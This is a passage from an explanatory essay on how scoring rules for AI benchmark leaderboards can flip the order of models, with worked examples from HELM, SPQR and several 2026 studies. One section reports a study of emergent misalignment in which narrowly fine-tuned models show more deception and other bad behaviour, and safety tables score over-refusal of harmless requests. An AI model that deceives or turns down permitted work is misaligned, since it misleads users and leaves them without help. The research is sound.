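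Weak baselines can have a similar effect. A baseline that comes last on every test doesn't change the gaps between the other methods, but one that is weak on most tests may still beat a stronger method on that method's worst test. Suppose B beats A on three safety tests, while A beats B on a test of over-refusal because B turns down many harmless requests. B leads by 3 points to 1. The researchers then add three lightly trained baselines, which are less safe than both methods and score between them on over-refusal. A now leads by 13 points to 12. B falls another point behind A for each baseline that beats it on over-refusal, so over-refusal counts more heavily as more such baselines are added.

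Adding an untreated model may not change the gap in rank between two trained ones. In the *PolicyAlign* results, the untreated model complied with more harmless requests than either trained version, so it would rank above both on that test rather than between them.

### Reversals in published results

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the MMLU subject High School World History. They took the 15 most accurate models with complete measurements and ranked them by their average rank across accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude-3-Opus came third, Qwen1.5 fourth and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, Claude-3-Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

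Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, so each of them gained a point on accuracy, which left the gaps between them unchanged. On time, Llama-2 was slower than GPT-3.5 but faster than Claude-3-Opus, so only GPT-3.5 of the two gained a point. One point can turn a one-point lead into a tie but not into a deficit, so unless ties affected the scores, Llama-2 must also have ranked between the two on length.

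Such flips turned up in 44 of the 57 subjects, partly because there are only three metrics. With three metrics, a model's total can take only 43 values, from 0 to 42 points, and neighbouring models are often a point or two apart. The 15 models also form 105 pairs, so a flip somewhere in the table is much more likely than a flip of one particular pair.

Perlitz and colleagues studied an earlier HELM release, which ranked 37 models by mean win rate over 16 scenarios, and found that the top two, davinci2 and Cohere XXL, changed places depending on whether Cohere Medium was included. To show how a weaker model can change the order of two stronger ones, they compare a model that scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests with one that scores 12, 12 and 8. The second wins two of the three tests. Adding a model that scores 9, 9 and 9 gives them four wins each, and adding another like it would put the first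 ahead.

They conclude that the mean win rate is unreliable and open to gaming. But the case of the two leaders is weaker evidence than it looks, because the top of that leaderboard was unstable for other reasons too. When the team redrew the test questions at random 1,000 times, neighbouring models near the top changed places in about 22% of draws on average. Treating each dataset separately, instead of grouping related datasets into scenarios, cut this to 14%. Two models this close could therefore appear in either order even if the pool stayed the same.

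### Significance tests on average ranks

A researcher may want to know whether a difference in average rank is larger than chance would produce. For the general point that rules built on ranks violate IIA, Gordienko and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Benavoli and colleagues. Significance tests on average ranks have the same weakness, as a common one, the Nemenyi test, shows. It declares two methods different if their average ranks differ by more than

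$$CD = q_n \sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)}{6m}}$$

where $q_n$ is a constant that depends on the number of methods. At the 5% level it is 1.960 for two methods and 2.343 for three.

Suppose method A beats method B on 13 of 20 tests. If they are the only methods in the table, their average ranks differ by 0.30, which is below the 0.44 threshold for significance. If we add a slightly worse copy of A, the copy ranks between A and B on the 13 tests that A wins, and the difference in average rank grows to 0.95. The threshold rises only to 0.74, so A is now "significantly better" than B, although neither method's scores have changed.

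| Pool | Difference in average rank | Threshold | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.44 | no |
| A, B and a slightly worse copy of A | 0.95 | 0.74 | yes |

A sign test avoids the problem because its result doesn't depend on which other methods are in the table. For a 13 to 7 split, it gives the probability that 20 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly, which is about 26%.

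### Why HELM stopped using win rates

HELM's maintainers chose the mean win rate knowing that it depends on which models are in the pool. In *HELM Lite*, a shorter version of the suite released in December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues concede that readers can't interpret a win rate without knowing the full set of models, but can interpret a plain average on its own. They still preferred win rates because HELM Lite scored some tasks by exact match and translation by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, and they considered averaging such different metrics "dubious semantically".

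*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 24 models on five benchmarks, put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the mean instead of using a rank rule. Averaging is easier to defend here because the metrics are more alike. On four of the five benchmarks, the score is the average verdict of the same two language models acting as judges. Kaiyom and colleagues also noted that the best models scored so high that the benchmarks might be close to saturation. Small differences between scores barely affect a mean but count in full under a rank rule, as with the MATH scores in Li's experiments.

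Later leaderboards, including *HELM Arabic* (2025) from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), also report mean scores. When CRFM, which maintains HELM, introduced HELM Capabilities in March 2025, it explained that it had dropped the mean win rate both because the win rate depends on the pool and because small variations in scores can invert ranks.

Both problems appear in the scores that the centre published that September for HELM Long Context, which tests models on very long inputs. Here are three of its eleven models:

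| Model | SQuAD | HotPotQA | Questions on novels | Summaries of novels | MRCR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.497 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.137 | 0.161 | 0.500 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.519 |

Flash Lite beats Nova Premier on three tests and loses on two. Maverick beats both on the three tests that Flash Lite wins and lands between them on the two that Nova Premier wins. Counting a tie as half a point, the rank points for different pools are:

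| Pool | Flash Lite | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|
| The two models alone | 3 | 2 |
| With Maverick | 3 | 4 |
| All eleven models | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Maverick is a competitor from another company with a higher mean score than both models, not a weak baseline or a near-copy of either. Nova Premier's mean score is higher than the other model's in every pool, but only by 0.003.

Comparing Maverick with GPT-4.1 mini, another model in the table, shows the second reason. Maverick wins three tests to two, but its leads on summaries and on MRCR are only 0.001 and 0.007, with 100 examples per test. GPT-4.1 mini's two leads are 0.04 and 0.09. A rank rule treats all of these as equal wins. The problem is worse when many models have similar scores. An extra 0.01 on summaries would have moved Palmyra X5 past three other models, while an extra 0.04 on the questions about novels would not have moved Nova Premier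 past any.

The mean has a drawback too, since it gives little weight to benchmarks on which models score similarly. Across the eleven models, summary scores range from 0.110 to 0.176 and SQuAD scores from 0.56 to 0.88, so the ability to summarise a novel hardly affects the ranking.

HELM is unlikely to change its rule again soon, because the project entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to its documentation, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. Other benchmarks still rank by points. Gordienko and colleagues name MTEB as the most notable one that uses the Borda count directly. MTEB compares text embeddings, which are numerical representations of text used in search.

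### Resistance to training on the tests

The mean win rate does better against a different kind of manipulation, training a model on a benchmark's data. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko and colleagues calculated, for each model on a leaderboard, the smallest number of tests its developer would have to train on to bring it to first place. They assumed that this training does not change the model's scores on the remaining tests and that the other models stay the same.

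One of their leaderboards covered 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 difficult tasks. The developer of the median model would have to train on 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the arithmetic mean. On MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, the medians were 44.5 subjects under the mean win rate and 16 under the arithmetic mean.

| Rule | Tasks to train on, of 24 | Can a newcomer reverse two other methods? |
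|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 | yes |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | no |
| Median score | 12 | no |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | not in their direct comparison |

An example with invented round figures shows why the first two rules differ so much. Suppose the leader averages 75%, a typical model averages 50%, and training on a task raises the typical model's score there to 100%. Under the mean score, a typical model that cheats this way is 25 points above the leader's average on each task it trains on and 25 points below it on every other task, so it overtakes the leader after training on 13 of the 24 tasks. Under the mean win rate, suppose the leader beats 95% of its rivals on a typical task and the cheating model beats 50%. Coming first on a task raises the cheating model's win rate there to 100%, only five points above the leader's, while it stays 45 points behind on every other task. It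 therefore has to train on 22 tasks to overtake the leader. Under pairwise majority, training on half the tasks is enough for at least a draw with every rival.

The paper also proves that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This gives little protection to a benchmark of ordinary size. With 24 tasks, a computer can try all of the roughly 16.8 million possible sets.

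Resistance to this kind of cheating is different from stability under changes of pool. In the study, one model's scores change while the set of competitors stays fixed, whereas stability concerns what happens when the scores of A and B stay fixed and the set of competitors changes. All four rules in the table do well on one property and badly on the other. For the mean win rate, both results follow from counting the rivals a method beats. Inflating a score beyond what is needed for first place doesn't help, but adding rivals can change the gap between two methods.

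A developer who finds it too expensive to train on 22 tasks could therefore enter more models instead. Suppose B leads A by 400 points on a leaderboard of this size, which is a difference of 0.37 percentage points in mean win rate, and A beats B on eight tasks. By entering 51 slightly worse copies of A, its developer could gain up to 408 points on B without falsifying any scores.

Which weakness matters more depends on who can exploit it. Public leaderboard operators usually cannot inspect entrants' training data, so they benefit from scoring that resists training on the tests, and they can limit near-copies by allowing one entry per model family. Researchers who compare alignment methods in a paper choose the rival methods and baselines themselves and often run all the training, so their readers have more reason to worry about which methods are in the pool.

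## Normalised averages and where their reference points come from

A plain average avoids the reversals that rank points allow, but it needs tests on a common scale. When the scales differ, researchers usually normalise each column before averaging. Most of their methods are versions of one formula. If $f_t$ and $h_t$ are the lower and upper reference points on test $t$, which become 0 and 1, the normalised score of method $i$ is

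$$z_{it} = \frac{s_{it} - f_t}{h_t - f_t}$$

The formula does not specify the two reference points. They may be the chance-level score and a perfect score, the scores of two fixed models, or the worst and best scores in the method pool, or one of them may be the score of the untreated model.

### Normalisation as weighting

Take two methods, A and B, and subtract one normalised score from the other:

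$$z_{At} - z_{Bt} = \frac{(s_{At} - f_t) - (s_{Bt} - f_t)}{h_t - f_t} = \frac{s_{At} - s_{Bt}}{h_t - f_t}$$

The lower reference point cancels in the numerator and survives only in the range $h_t - f_t$. A therefore has the higher average exactly when

$$\sum_t w_t\,(s_{At} - s_{Bt}) > 0, \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{h_t - f_t}$$

Averaging normalised scores gives the same ranking as a weighted average of the raw scores, in which each test's weight is one divided by the range between its reference points. The reference points therefore determine how much a raw point on each test counts, whereas the raw mean counts a point on every test equally.

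For example, guessing on a test with four options per question gets about 25% right, so a researcher may set $f = 25$ and $h = 100$ to correct for chance. Subtracting 25 lowers every method's score equally, so only dividing by 75 instead of 100 can change their order. The division makes each point on this test count a third more than a point on a test with open questions. If A leads by 6 points on the multiple-choice test and B leads by 7 on the open one, B has the higher raw average. After the correction, A's lead is 0.080 and B's is 0.070, so A has the higher average.

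A trivial system can take the place of chance. *Persistence Floors* (2026), which examines models that predict how a scene will develop, sets the lower reference point at the score of a program that copies the last frame. On one task copying already scores 0.8103, so a model's raw score of 0.9919 becomes

$$\frac{0.9919 - 0.8103}{1 - 0.8103} \approx 0.96$$

For another model on the same task, the copying score varied by 0.595 across three ways of computing it. If a shift of that size took the score from, say, 0.2 to 0.8, the task's weight in a multi-task average would change severalfold.

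The lower reference point cancels out of the comparison between A and B only if both use the same one and the normalised scores are combined with an arithmetic mean. With a harmonic mean, adding 0.1 to every method's score on one test can change the ranking of the methods.

### The pool's worst and best scores

On the min-max mean, A led B by 0.917 to 0.75 in the invented table from the first section. Now add a fourth method, C, which scores 10 on test 1 and 40 on test 2:

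| Method | Test 1 | Test 2 | Min-max mean without C | Min-max mean with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 0.750 | 0.938 |
| D | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| C | 10 | 40 | – | 0.333 |

C scores below A and B on both tests, but adding it puts B ahead of A. The range on test 1 grows from 20 points to 80, so A's ten-point lead there shrinks from 0.5 to 0.125 when normalised. B's ten-point lead on test 2 stays at 0.167 because C falls inside the existing range. Any new method scoring below 30 on test 1 and between 0 and 60 on test 2 would have had the same effect.

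C would not have changed the gap between A and B under the Borda count, because a newcomer affects the gap in rank points only if it lands between the two on some test. It affects the gap in min-max means only if it sets a new worst or best score on some test. A reader concerned about which models were included can therefore focus on close competitors when a paper uses rank points, and on the extreme rows when it uses min-max scores. In safety tables, the extreme rows are often broken models. Suppose a new method refuses more harmless requests than its rival, and its developers include a baseline that refuses nearly everything. The baseline widens the range of over-refusal scores, so the new method's weakness there counts for less.

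Welfare economists call the same rule relative utilitarianism. It rescales each person's utilities so that the worst available option is 0 and the best is 1, then ranks the options by their totals. In 1999 Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens proved that it is the only rule that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's conditions in a setting where people also have preferences over lotteries. In place of IIA, they required only that redundant options make no difference. An option is redundant if everyone considers it exactly as good as one particular lottery over the other options. In a score table, a redundant method is one whose scores match a fixed blend of other methods' scores, such as 70% of A's plus 30% of D's on every test. A blend can't set a new extreme, so it can't move the reference points. C is not redundant, because it scores below every other method on test 1.

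When applied to people, the rule has some appeal as equal treatment, because nobody gains influence by having more intense preferences. The case for treating tests equally in this sense seems weaker, because the gap between the worst and best method may be fifty points on one test and half a point of noise on another.

Some researchers take only the upper reference point from the pool. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *OFMU*, divide each score by the best score on that metric and then average. One of their experiments asks a small Llama model to forget 5% of a set of questions about fictitious authors. The metrics are forget quality, which is 1 for a model retrained from scratch without those questions, the model's remaining utility, and a truth ratio. Their definition takes the maximum over "methods" without specifying whether the retrained model is one of them. The last two columns below,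 recomputed from the printed scores, show both readings:

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | Truth ratio | Average, retrained model counted | Average, not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFMU | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.704 | 0.987 |
| RMU | nearly 0 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.597 | 0.862 |

If the retrained model is included, the best forget quality is 1 and RMU beats NPO. Without it, the best is 0.15, so each point of forget quality has nearly seven times the weight, and NPO comfortably beats RMU. OFMU, the paper's own method, leads the other unlearning methods either way.

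*When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares the software harnesses that let models act as agents, also uses best scores as reference points. It states that a different panel of candidates can change these reference points.

Standardisation uses the pool's mean and standard deviation instead of its extremes. In *Forget Many, Forget Right*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare ways of removing many concepts from an image generator at once. They measure how often a classifier still recognises the removed objects and how well the model's other pictures match their prompts (the CLIP score). They standardise both measures, map the results to between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, and multiply their harmonic mean by 100.

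In their test with 50 kinds of object, two methods, UCE and RECE, brought recognition down to 0% but ruined the generator, with CLIP scores of about 22. Every other method scored between 28 and 31.3. With the two failures in the table, the mean CLIP score is 28.2 and the standard deviation 3.4, so the method ESD, at 28.21, looks average. Without them the mean rises to 30.0 and the standard deviation falls to 1.1, which leaves ESD 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. These are the consequences, recomputed from the printed table:

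| Method | Removed objects still recognised | CLIP score | Combined score, all methods | Combined score without UCE and RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaPre | 3.9% | 29.41 | 65.3 | about 52 |
| ESD | 19.6% | 28.21 | 56.4 | about 28 |
| MACE | 78.9% | 31.23 | 38.1 | about 44 |

Both columns include the untreated generator in the mean and standard deviation, since the printed scores of all but one method can be reproduced only that way. ScaPre, the paper's own method, stays first when two methods that nobody would use for this task are left out. But that change alone moves ESD, which removed most of the objects, below MACE, which left recognition close to the untreated model's 87.7%.

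### Fixed results and fixed models

Reference points from outside the pool prevent such reversals, although they can be faulty. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), a full score on each of 18 tasks corresponds to the result of one award-winning competition paper. Two of these results were unusable. One came from a crop-planting plan whose constraints cannot all hold at once. The other was a speed of 1.41 metres per second in a problem about a dragon dance, which would have made one of the dragon's handles move too fast. The benchmark uses a recomputed optimum in place of the first and 1.25 metres per second in place of the second. A wrong reference distorts a task's weight equally for everyone, and a new entrant can't make the distortion worse.

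Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of fixed models. Reflection, a company that builds open-weight language models, needed one number for comparing variants of its model Beam during training. For each evaluation, the lower reference was the score of a model that Beam should at least match, and the upper reference was the score of a stronger model that served as the current target. Scores outside that range stayed as they were, so a variant could score below 0 or above 1. The team averaged the normalised scores within categories such as instruction following and safety, then averaged the categories. An evaluation's weight in the total was therefore

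$$w_e = \frac{1}{|C|\,|E_c|\,(h_e - f_e)}$$

where $|C|$ is the number of categories and $|E_c|$ the number of evaluations in category $c$. An evaluation in a category of two counts five times as much as one in a category of ten, if their ranges are equal.

As Beam improved, the team replaced the upper references with stronger models. Reflection cautions that aggregate scores are directly comparable only when they use the same set of references. Changing the references can also change the order of two variants. In an invented example, both lower references are 50, and a new target model raises the two upper references from 60 each to 70 and 62.

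| Variant | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Mean, old references | Mean, new references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 58 | 54 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Y | 54 | 57 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

The new target is much better on evaluation 1, so the range there doubles and each point counts half as much toward the average. A team that uses the average to decide what to improve, as Reflection did, then gets less credit per point on the evaluations where its target has moved furthest ahead.

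A model that is stronger overall may still be weaker on some evaluations. If the two reference models score 80 and 81 on an evaluation, a one-point difference on it changes the normalised score by a whole unit. If the model that is stronger overall scores lower, the range is negative and a worse result raises the average. Reference scores also contain sampling error. Reflection resampled the evaluation tasks 10,000 times to get confidence intervals for the difference between two variants, but it held the reference scores fixed and acknowledges that the intervals leave out uncertainty about them.

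The choice of source decides when a newcomer can reverse the order of A and B in an ordinary average:

| Source of the reference points | Can a newcomer reverse A and B? |
|---|---|
| Chance and a perfect score | No |
| Two fixed models | Only if researchers adopt it as a new reference |
| Worst and best in the pool | Yes, if it sets a new extreme on some test |
| Mean and standard deviation of the pool | Yes, if it changes the relative spread of the tests |
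| The untreated model and a fixed limit | No |

### Ratios to a baseline

Dividing each score by a baseline's score $b_t$ on test $t$ is the same formula with $f_t = 0$ and $h_t = b_t$. An ordinary average of these ratios weights each test by $1/b_t$, so the tests on which the baseline scores lowest count most.

Average percentage improvements also depend on their reference points, which are the baseline scores. *Prompt2Skill* (2026), which presents a way to improve the written skills that language models use, averages relative changes over 19 model-benchmark pairs and reports gains of 36.1% over using the model directly and 83.0% over off-the-shelf skills. Its appendix warns that a pair with a small baseline score can contribute a large relative change. Going from 2% to 4% correct adds 100% to the sum, while going from 50% to 60% adds only 20%.

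Averaging ratios can give contradictory results. If method X scores twice as high as method Y on one test and half as high on another, the average of X's ratios to Y is $(2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25$. The average of Y's ratios to X is also 1.25, so each method appears 25% better than the other.

The geometric mean removes this problem, because the baseline comes out as a common factor:

$$\Big(\prod_t \frac{s_{it}}{b_t}\Big)^{1/m} = \frac{\big(\prod_t s_{it}\big)^{1/m}}{\big(\prod_t b_t\big)^{1/m}}$$

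The denominator is the same for every method, so changing the baseline rescales all the results without altering their order. Philip Fleming and John Wallace made this argument in 1986 about speed tests for computers, where it was common to divide every machine's times by those of a reference machine. Here are the average ratios for A (90 and 50) and B (80 and 60) from the invented table, when C or B itself is the baseline:

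| Baseline (test 1, test 2) | Arithmetic mean, A | Arithmetic mean, B | Geometric mean, A | Geometric mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (10, 40) | 5.125 | 4.750 | 3.354 | 3.464 |
| B (80, 60) | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 1.000 |

The arithmetic mean ranks A first with one baseline and B first with the other, but the geometric mean puts B ahead by 3.3% with either baseline.

C's score of 10 on test 1 also has opposite effects on the two kinds of average. In the min-max average, C was the worst method, so its score widened the range and made A's lead on that test count less, whereas dividing by the same score in a ratio makes the lead count more. Including a weak model in the pool is therefore a different decision from dividing by its scores, even though both can look like comparing against a baseline.

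The geometric mean solves only the problem of choosing a baseline. It still requires scores above zero, and it treats a rise from 1% to 2% the same as a rise from 40% to 80%. Capping the ratios also means that the ranking can depend on the baseline again. *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. To check that such a model has otherwise kept its abilities, the paper divides the model's accuracy by that of the untreated model and counts any ratio above 1 as 1. This makes sense if the aim is only to avoid damage, but two models that both exceed the untreated one then tie on that test, and using a stronger untreated model could separate them again.

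### Dividing by the remaining headroom

The untreated model can also serve as the zero point. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated requests. They fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour before and after. If a model shows behaviour $b$ at rate $r_b$ before fine-tuning and $r'_b$ after it, its score is

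$$\Delta_b = \frac{r'_b - r_b}{1 - r_b}$$

The denominator is the headroom, the amount by which the rate could still rise. A score of 0 means no change, and a score of 1 means the model now shows the behaviour every time. We divide by the headroom because a model that already deceives in 60% of cases can get worse by only 40 percentage points.

This can change which model looks worst. On deception, the printed averages for two models are:

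| | Ministral-3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate before fine-tuning | 0.578 | 0.401 |
| Average rise | 0.273 | 0.353 |
| Headroom | 0.422 | 0.599 |
| Rise divided by headroom | 0.641 | 0.587 |

The last row differs slightly from what the rows above it would give because Domingues and colleagues divide for each dataset before averaging. Gemma's deception rate rose more, but Ministral's rose by a larger share of its headroom. Across all eight models, dividing by headroom moves Ministral from third to first on deception and Gemma-4-31B from seventh to fifth.

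Neither order is a mistake. The formula can also be written as

$$\Delta_b = 1 - \frac{1 - r'_b}{1 - r_b}$$

which is the share of a model's good responses that fine-tuning destroyed. Ministral lost about 65% of its non-deceptive responses and Gemma about 59%. Someone who wants to know how many extra deceptive answers fine-tuning causes per hundred should use the raw rise. Someone who wants to know how much of the existing good behaviour survives should use the normalised score.

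Here A and B don't share a lower reference point, so the cancellation at the start of this section fails and each model has its own weights. For Ministral, an extra point of deception counts 2.4 times as much as an extra point of anti-human sentiment, which the untreated model almost never showed. For Gemma-4-31B, which started with a deception rate of 0.703, it counts 3.4 times as much. No rise can score more than 1, but if fine-tuning removed all of Gemma-4-31B's deception, the score would be −2.37, enough to cancel large increases in other behaviours.

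In this study, the division used to normalise the scores does not affect the overall ranking. Averaging each model's eight raw increases from the printed table ranks the eight models in the same order as the published leaderboard. The reference points also come from each model's own earlier scores, so adding a ninth model would not change the order of the first eight.

### A worked example: SPQR

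SPQR, the image-safety benchmark by Alam and colleagues, uses several sources of reference points in one score. It compares eleven ways of making the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.5 safe, on four axes:

- Safety is $1 - h/100$, where $h$ is the percentage of harmful images. Its reference points are fixed at 0% and 100%.
- Prompt adherence is the CLIP score divided by that of an untreated newer model, Stable Diffusion 3.
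- Quality comes from the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, rescaled between the worst and best methods in the pool.
- Robustness depends on $\Delta_h$, the change in $h$ after further fine-tuning on harmless images, through the formula $1/(1 + e^{\Delta_h})$.

For quality, the exact formula is

$$Q_i = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\frac{\max_j \text{FID}_j - \text{FID}_i}{\max_j \text{FID}_j - \min_j \text{FID}_j}$$

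The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the worst method from scoring exactly zero. The paper's suggested value is 0.001, but the lowest and highest printed values for Stable Diffusion v1.5 are 0.050 and 0.950, which implies that $\varepsilon$ was 0.05.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores on the four axes. The table gives results for the general setting, in which the further fine-tuning uses ordinary photographs. The Borda points and the last column are recomputed from the printed scores. Ties count as half a point.

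| Method | Safety | Prompt | Quality | Robustness | SPQR | Borda points | SPQR without EraseDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.938 | 0.973 | 0.934 | 0.980 | 0.956 | 31 | 0.953 |
| UCE | 0.926 | 0.977 | 0.919 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 28 | 0.935 |
| ESD | 0.936 | 0.963 | 0.950 | 0.684 | 0.866 | 26.5 | 0.866 |
| SPM | 0.920 | 0.980 | 0.946 | 0.684 | 0.865 | 26.5 | 0.864 |
| MACE | 0.996 | 0.890 | 0.907 | 0.657 | 0.842 | 21.5 | 0.835 |
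| SalUn | 0.998 | 0.843 | 0.724 | 0.726 | 0.809 | 21.5 | 0.753 |
| STEREO | 0.992 | 0.927 | 0.902 | 0.383 | 0.689 | 18 | 0.684 |
| Scissorhands | 0.996 | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.477 | 0.575 | 13.5 | 0.163 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.894 | 0.953 | 0.780 | 0.159 | 0.411 | 12 | 0.402 |
| FMN | 0.884 | 0.940 | 0.770 | 0.149 | 0.392 | 8 | 0.383 |
| EraseDiff | 0.988 | 0.593 | 0.050 | 0.726 | 0.166 | 13.5 | – |

RECE comes first under the harmonic mean and the Borda count, and also under the arithmetic mean, with 0.956 to UCE's 0.941. (The paper's text gives RECE's overall score as 0.608, but its four axis scores yield the table's 0.956.)

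Now leave out EraseDiff, which came last. Scissorhands becomes the method with the worst image quality, and the other quality scores have to be rescaled:

$$Q'_i = 0.05 + 0.9 \times \frac{Q_i - 0.411}{0.950 - 0.411}$$

Scissorhands drops from 0.411 to 0.05 on quality, although its images are the same as before. The harmonic mean adds up reciprocals, and $1/0.05 = 20$ is far more than the other three terms combined, which come to about 4.5. Its overall score falls from 0.575 to about 0.163. AdvUnlearn's quality falls only from 0.780 to 0.666, and its overall score from 0.411 to about 0.402. Scissorhands therefore falls below AdvUnlearn, going from eighth of eleven methods to last of ten. This reversal doesn't depend on the smoothing constant. With a constant of 0.001, the overall score of Scissorhands falls from 0.570 to 0.004, while AdvUnlearn's goes from 0.413 to 0.403.

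An arithmetic mean would make the fall smaller, but the ranking would still depend on which methods are in the pool. Removing EraseDiff narrows the range of image quality, so each point of quality counts 67% more. SalUn is more robust than STEREO but has worse image quality. It scores higher than STEREO with EraseDiff in the pool (0.823 to 0.801) and lower without it (0.785 to 0.793).

RECE stays first if any one competitor is removed, but not if the comparison is restricted to the five methods with the highest published scores. Those methods' quality scores lie between 0.907 and 0.950, and rescaling stretches that narrow band over the whole range. RECE's quality score becomes 0.615 and its overall score 0.844, behind ESD with 0.866 and SPM with 0.847.

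The robustness axis also has an odd zero point. A method whose harmfulness does not change after fine-tuning scores 0.5, since $e^0 = 1$, so RECE's 0.980 means its model became less harmful. If $h$ is a percentage here, as in the safety formula, FMN's score of 0.149 corresponds to a rise of only 1.7 percentage points in harmful images. The curve is steep when the change in harmfulness is near zero, where one percentage point moves robustness by about 0.25 but safety by only 0.01.

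Alam and colleagues tested some of these choices. They recomputed the ranking in nine variants that changed the normalisation, the axis weights or the steepness of the robustness curve. The rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.964, and the top three methods never changed. They conclude that the main findings do not depend on such choices. Their evidence supports this for the top of the table, although all nine variants used the same eleven methods.

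A rank correlation of 0.964 can also leave room for large changes lower in the ranking. Removing EraseDiff sends Scissorhands to the bottom of the remaining ten methods, yet their new order still has a correlation of 0.964 with their original order. The paper reports that the only reordering in its variants was between EraseDiff and FMN, under the changed normalisations. Recomputing the flattest-curve variant from the printed scores reproduces the reported 0.964, but Scissorhands also drops below AdvUnlearn and FMN, and SalUn and STEREO change places.

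One of the nine variants replaces the pool's worst and best FID with fixed limits of 0 and 400, so removing EraseDiff would leave every other method's quality score, and therefore its overall score, unchanged. This variant's ranking of the eleven methods differs from the published order only in a swap of two adjacent methods, a rank correlation of 0.991.

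## Rank points against normalised averages on one comparison of training methods

The Borda count and the min-max mean can both change the order of two methods when a third is added to the comparison. Even without an addition, they can rank methods differently from the raw mean. This happens in Li's study, where the scores of five training methods differed widely on one mathematics test and hardly at all on another.

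### Eight algorithms on the same code and data

Li's study, a single-author preprint from March 2026, tests alignment algorithms on mathematics and general reasoning. It does not test safety, so it doesn't show which method makes a model less harmful. It is useful here because little varies apart from the method. A paper that introduces a new algorithm usually has its own base model, data and code, so readers can't tell how much of a gain comes from those. Li built a framework, OXRL, in which 51 algorithms share the code for loading models, feeding in data and marking answers, and each supplies only its own loss function. The study comprises about 240 training runs, all starting from Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, and cost roughly $705 in computing time.

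The main comparison covers eight algorithms and four model sizes, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, although not every algorithm ran at every size. The training data came from the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a school arithmetic test. SFT trained the model to imitate correct solutions. DPO, KTO, SimPO and IPO (a version of DPO with a squared loss) trained it on better and worse answers that it had written itself. SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO use online reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each problem during training and learns from how each one scores relative to the others.

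In a second experiment, Li trained the 20 versions of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, five times each with different random seeds.

Five of the eight algorithms were also tested on MATH, the competition-level test, at the 1.5-billion-parameter size. The first two columns below are the published percentages of problems solved, and the other three are recomputed from them.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Raw mean | Min-max mean | Borda points |
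|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.00 | 26.58 | 42.29 | 0.574 | 5 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 27.04 | 40.70 | 0.906 | 7 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 26.64 | 38.90 | 0.452 | 4 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 26.50 | 37.79 | 0.269 | 1 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 26.72 | 32.70 | 0.204 | 3 |

### SGRPO or SFT

The raw mean puts SGRPO first. The min-max mean and the Borda count both put SFT first, and by a comfortable distance.

SGRPO leads SFT by 3.64 points on GSM8K and trails it by 0.46 on MATH. SFT ranks higher in a weighted average of the two tests only if a point on MATH counts at least 7.9 times as much as a point on GSM8K. The raw mean counts them equally, so SGRPO ranks higher. The min-max mean divides each test's scores by their range, which is 19.33 points on GSM8K and 0.54 on MATH. A point on MATH then counts almost 36 times as much, and SFT ranks higher. Solving one more MATH problem raises a method's min-max mean about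 as much as solving nine more GSM8K problems.

SFT also wins the Borda count, which ignores the ranges and gives a method one point for each competitor it beats on each benchmark. No method comes between SGRPO and SFT on GSM8K, so SGRPO gains only one point on SFT there. On MATH, SimPO and KTO come between them, so SFT gains three points on SGRPO. Without SimPO and KTO in the table, SGRPO and SFT would tie with three points each, but SFT would still win on the min-max mean.

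Other voting rules also tend to favour SFT. *Vote'n'Rank*, by Rofin and colleagues, offers eight, and SFT wins this table outright under four: Borda, Copeland, Dowdall (which gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on) and a threshold rule that favours the methods with the fewest last places. Under three more, SFT and SGRPO tie. The last, the Condorcet rule, produces no winner, because no method beats each rival on more tests than it loses to that rival. SGRPO never wins alone because all eight rules use only the order of the scores, and SFT's first and second places are better than SGRPO's first and fourth.

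### How much half a point can decide

A score of 26.6% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.266 \times 0.734}{5000}} \approx 0.0062$$

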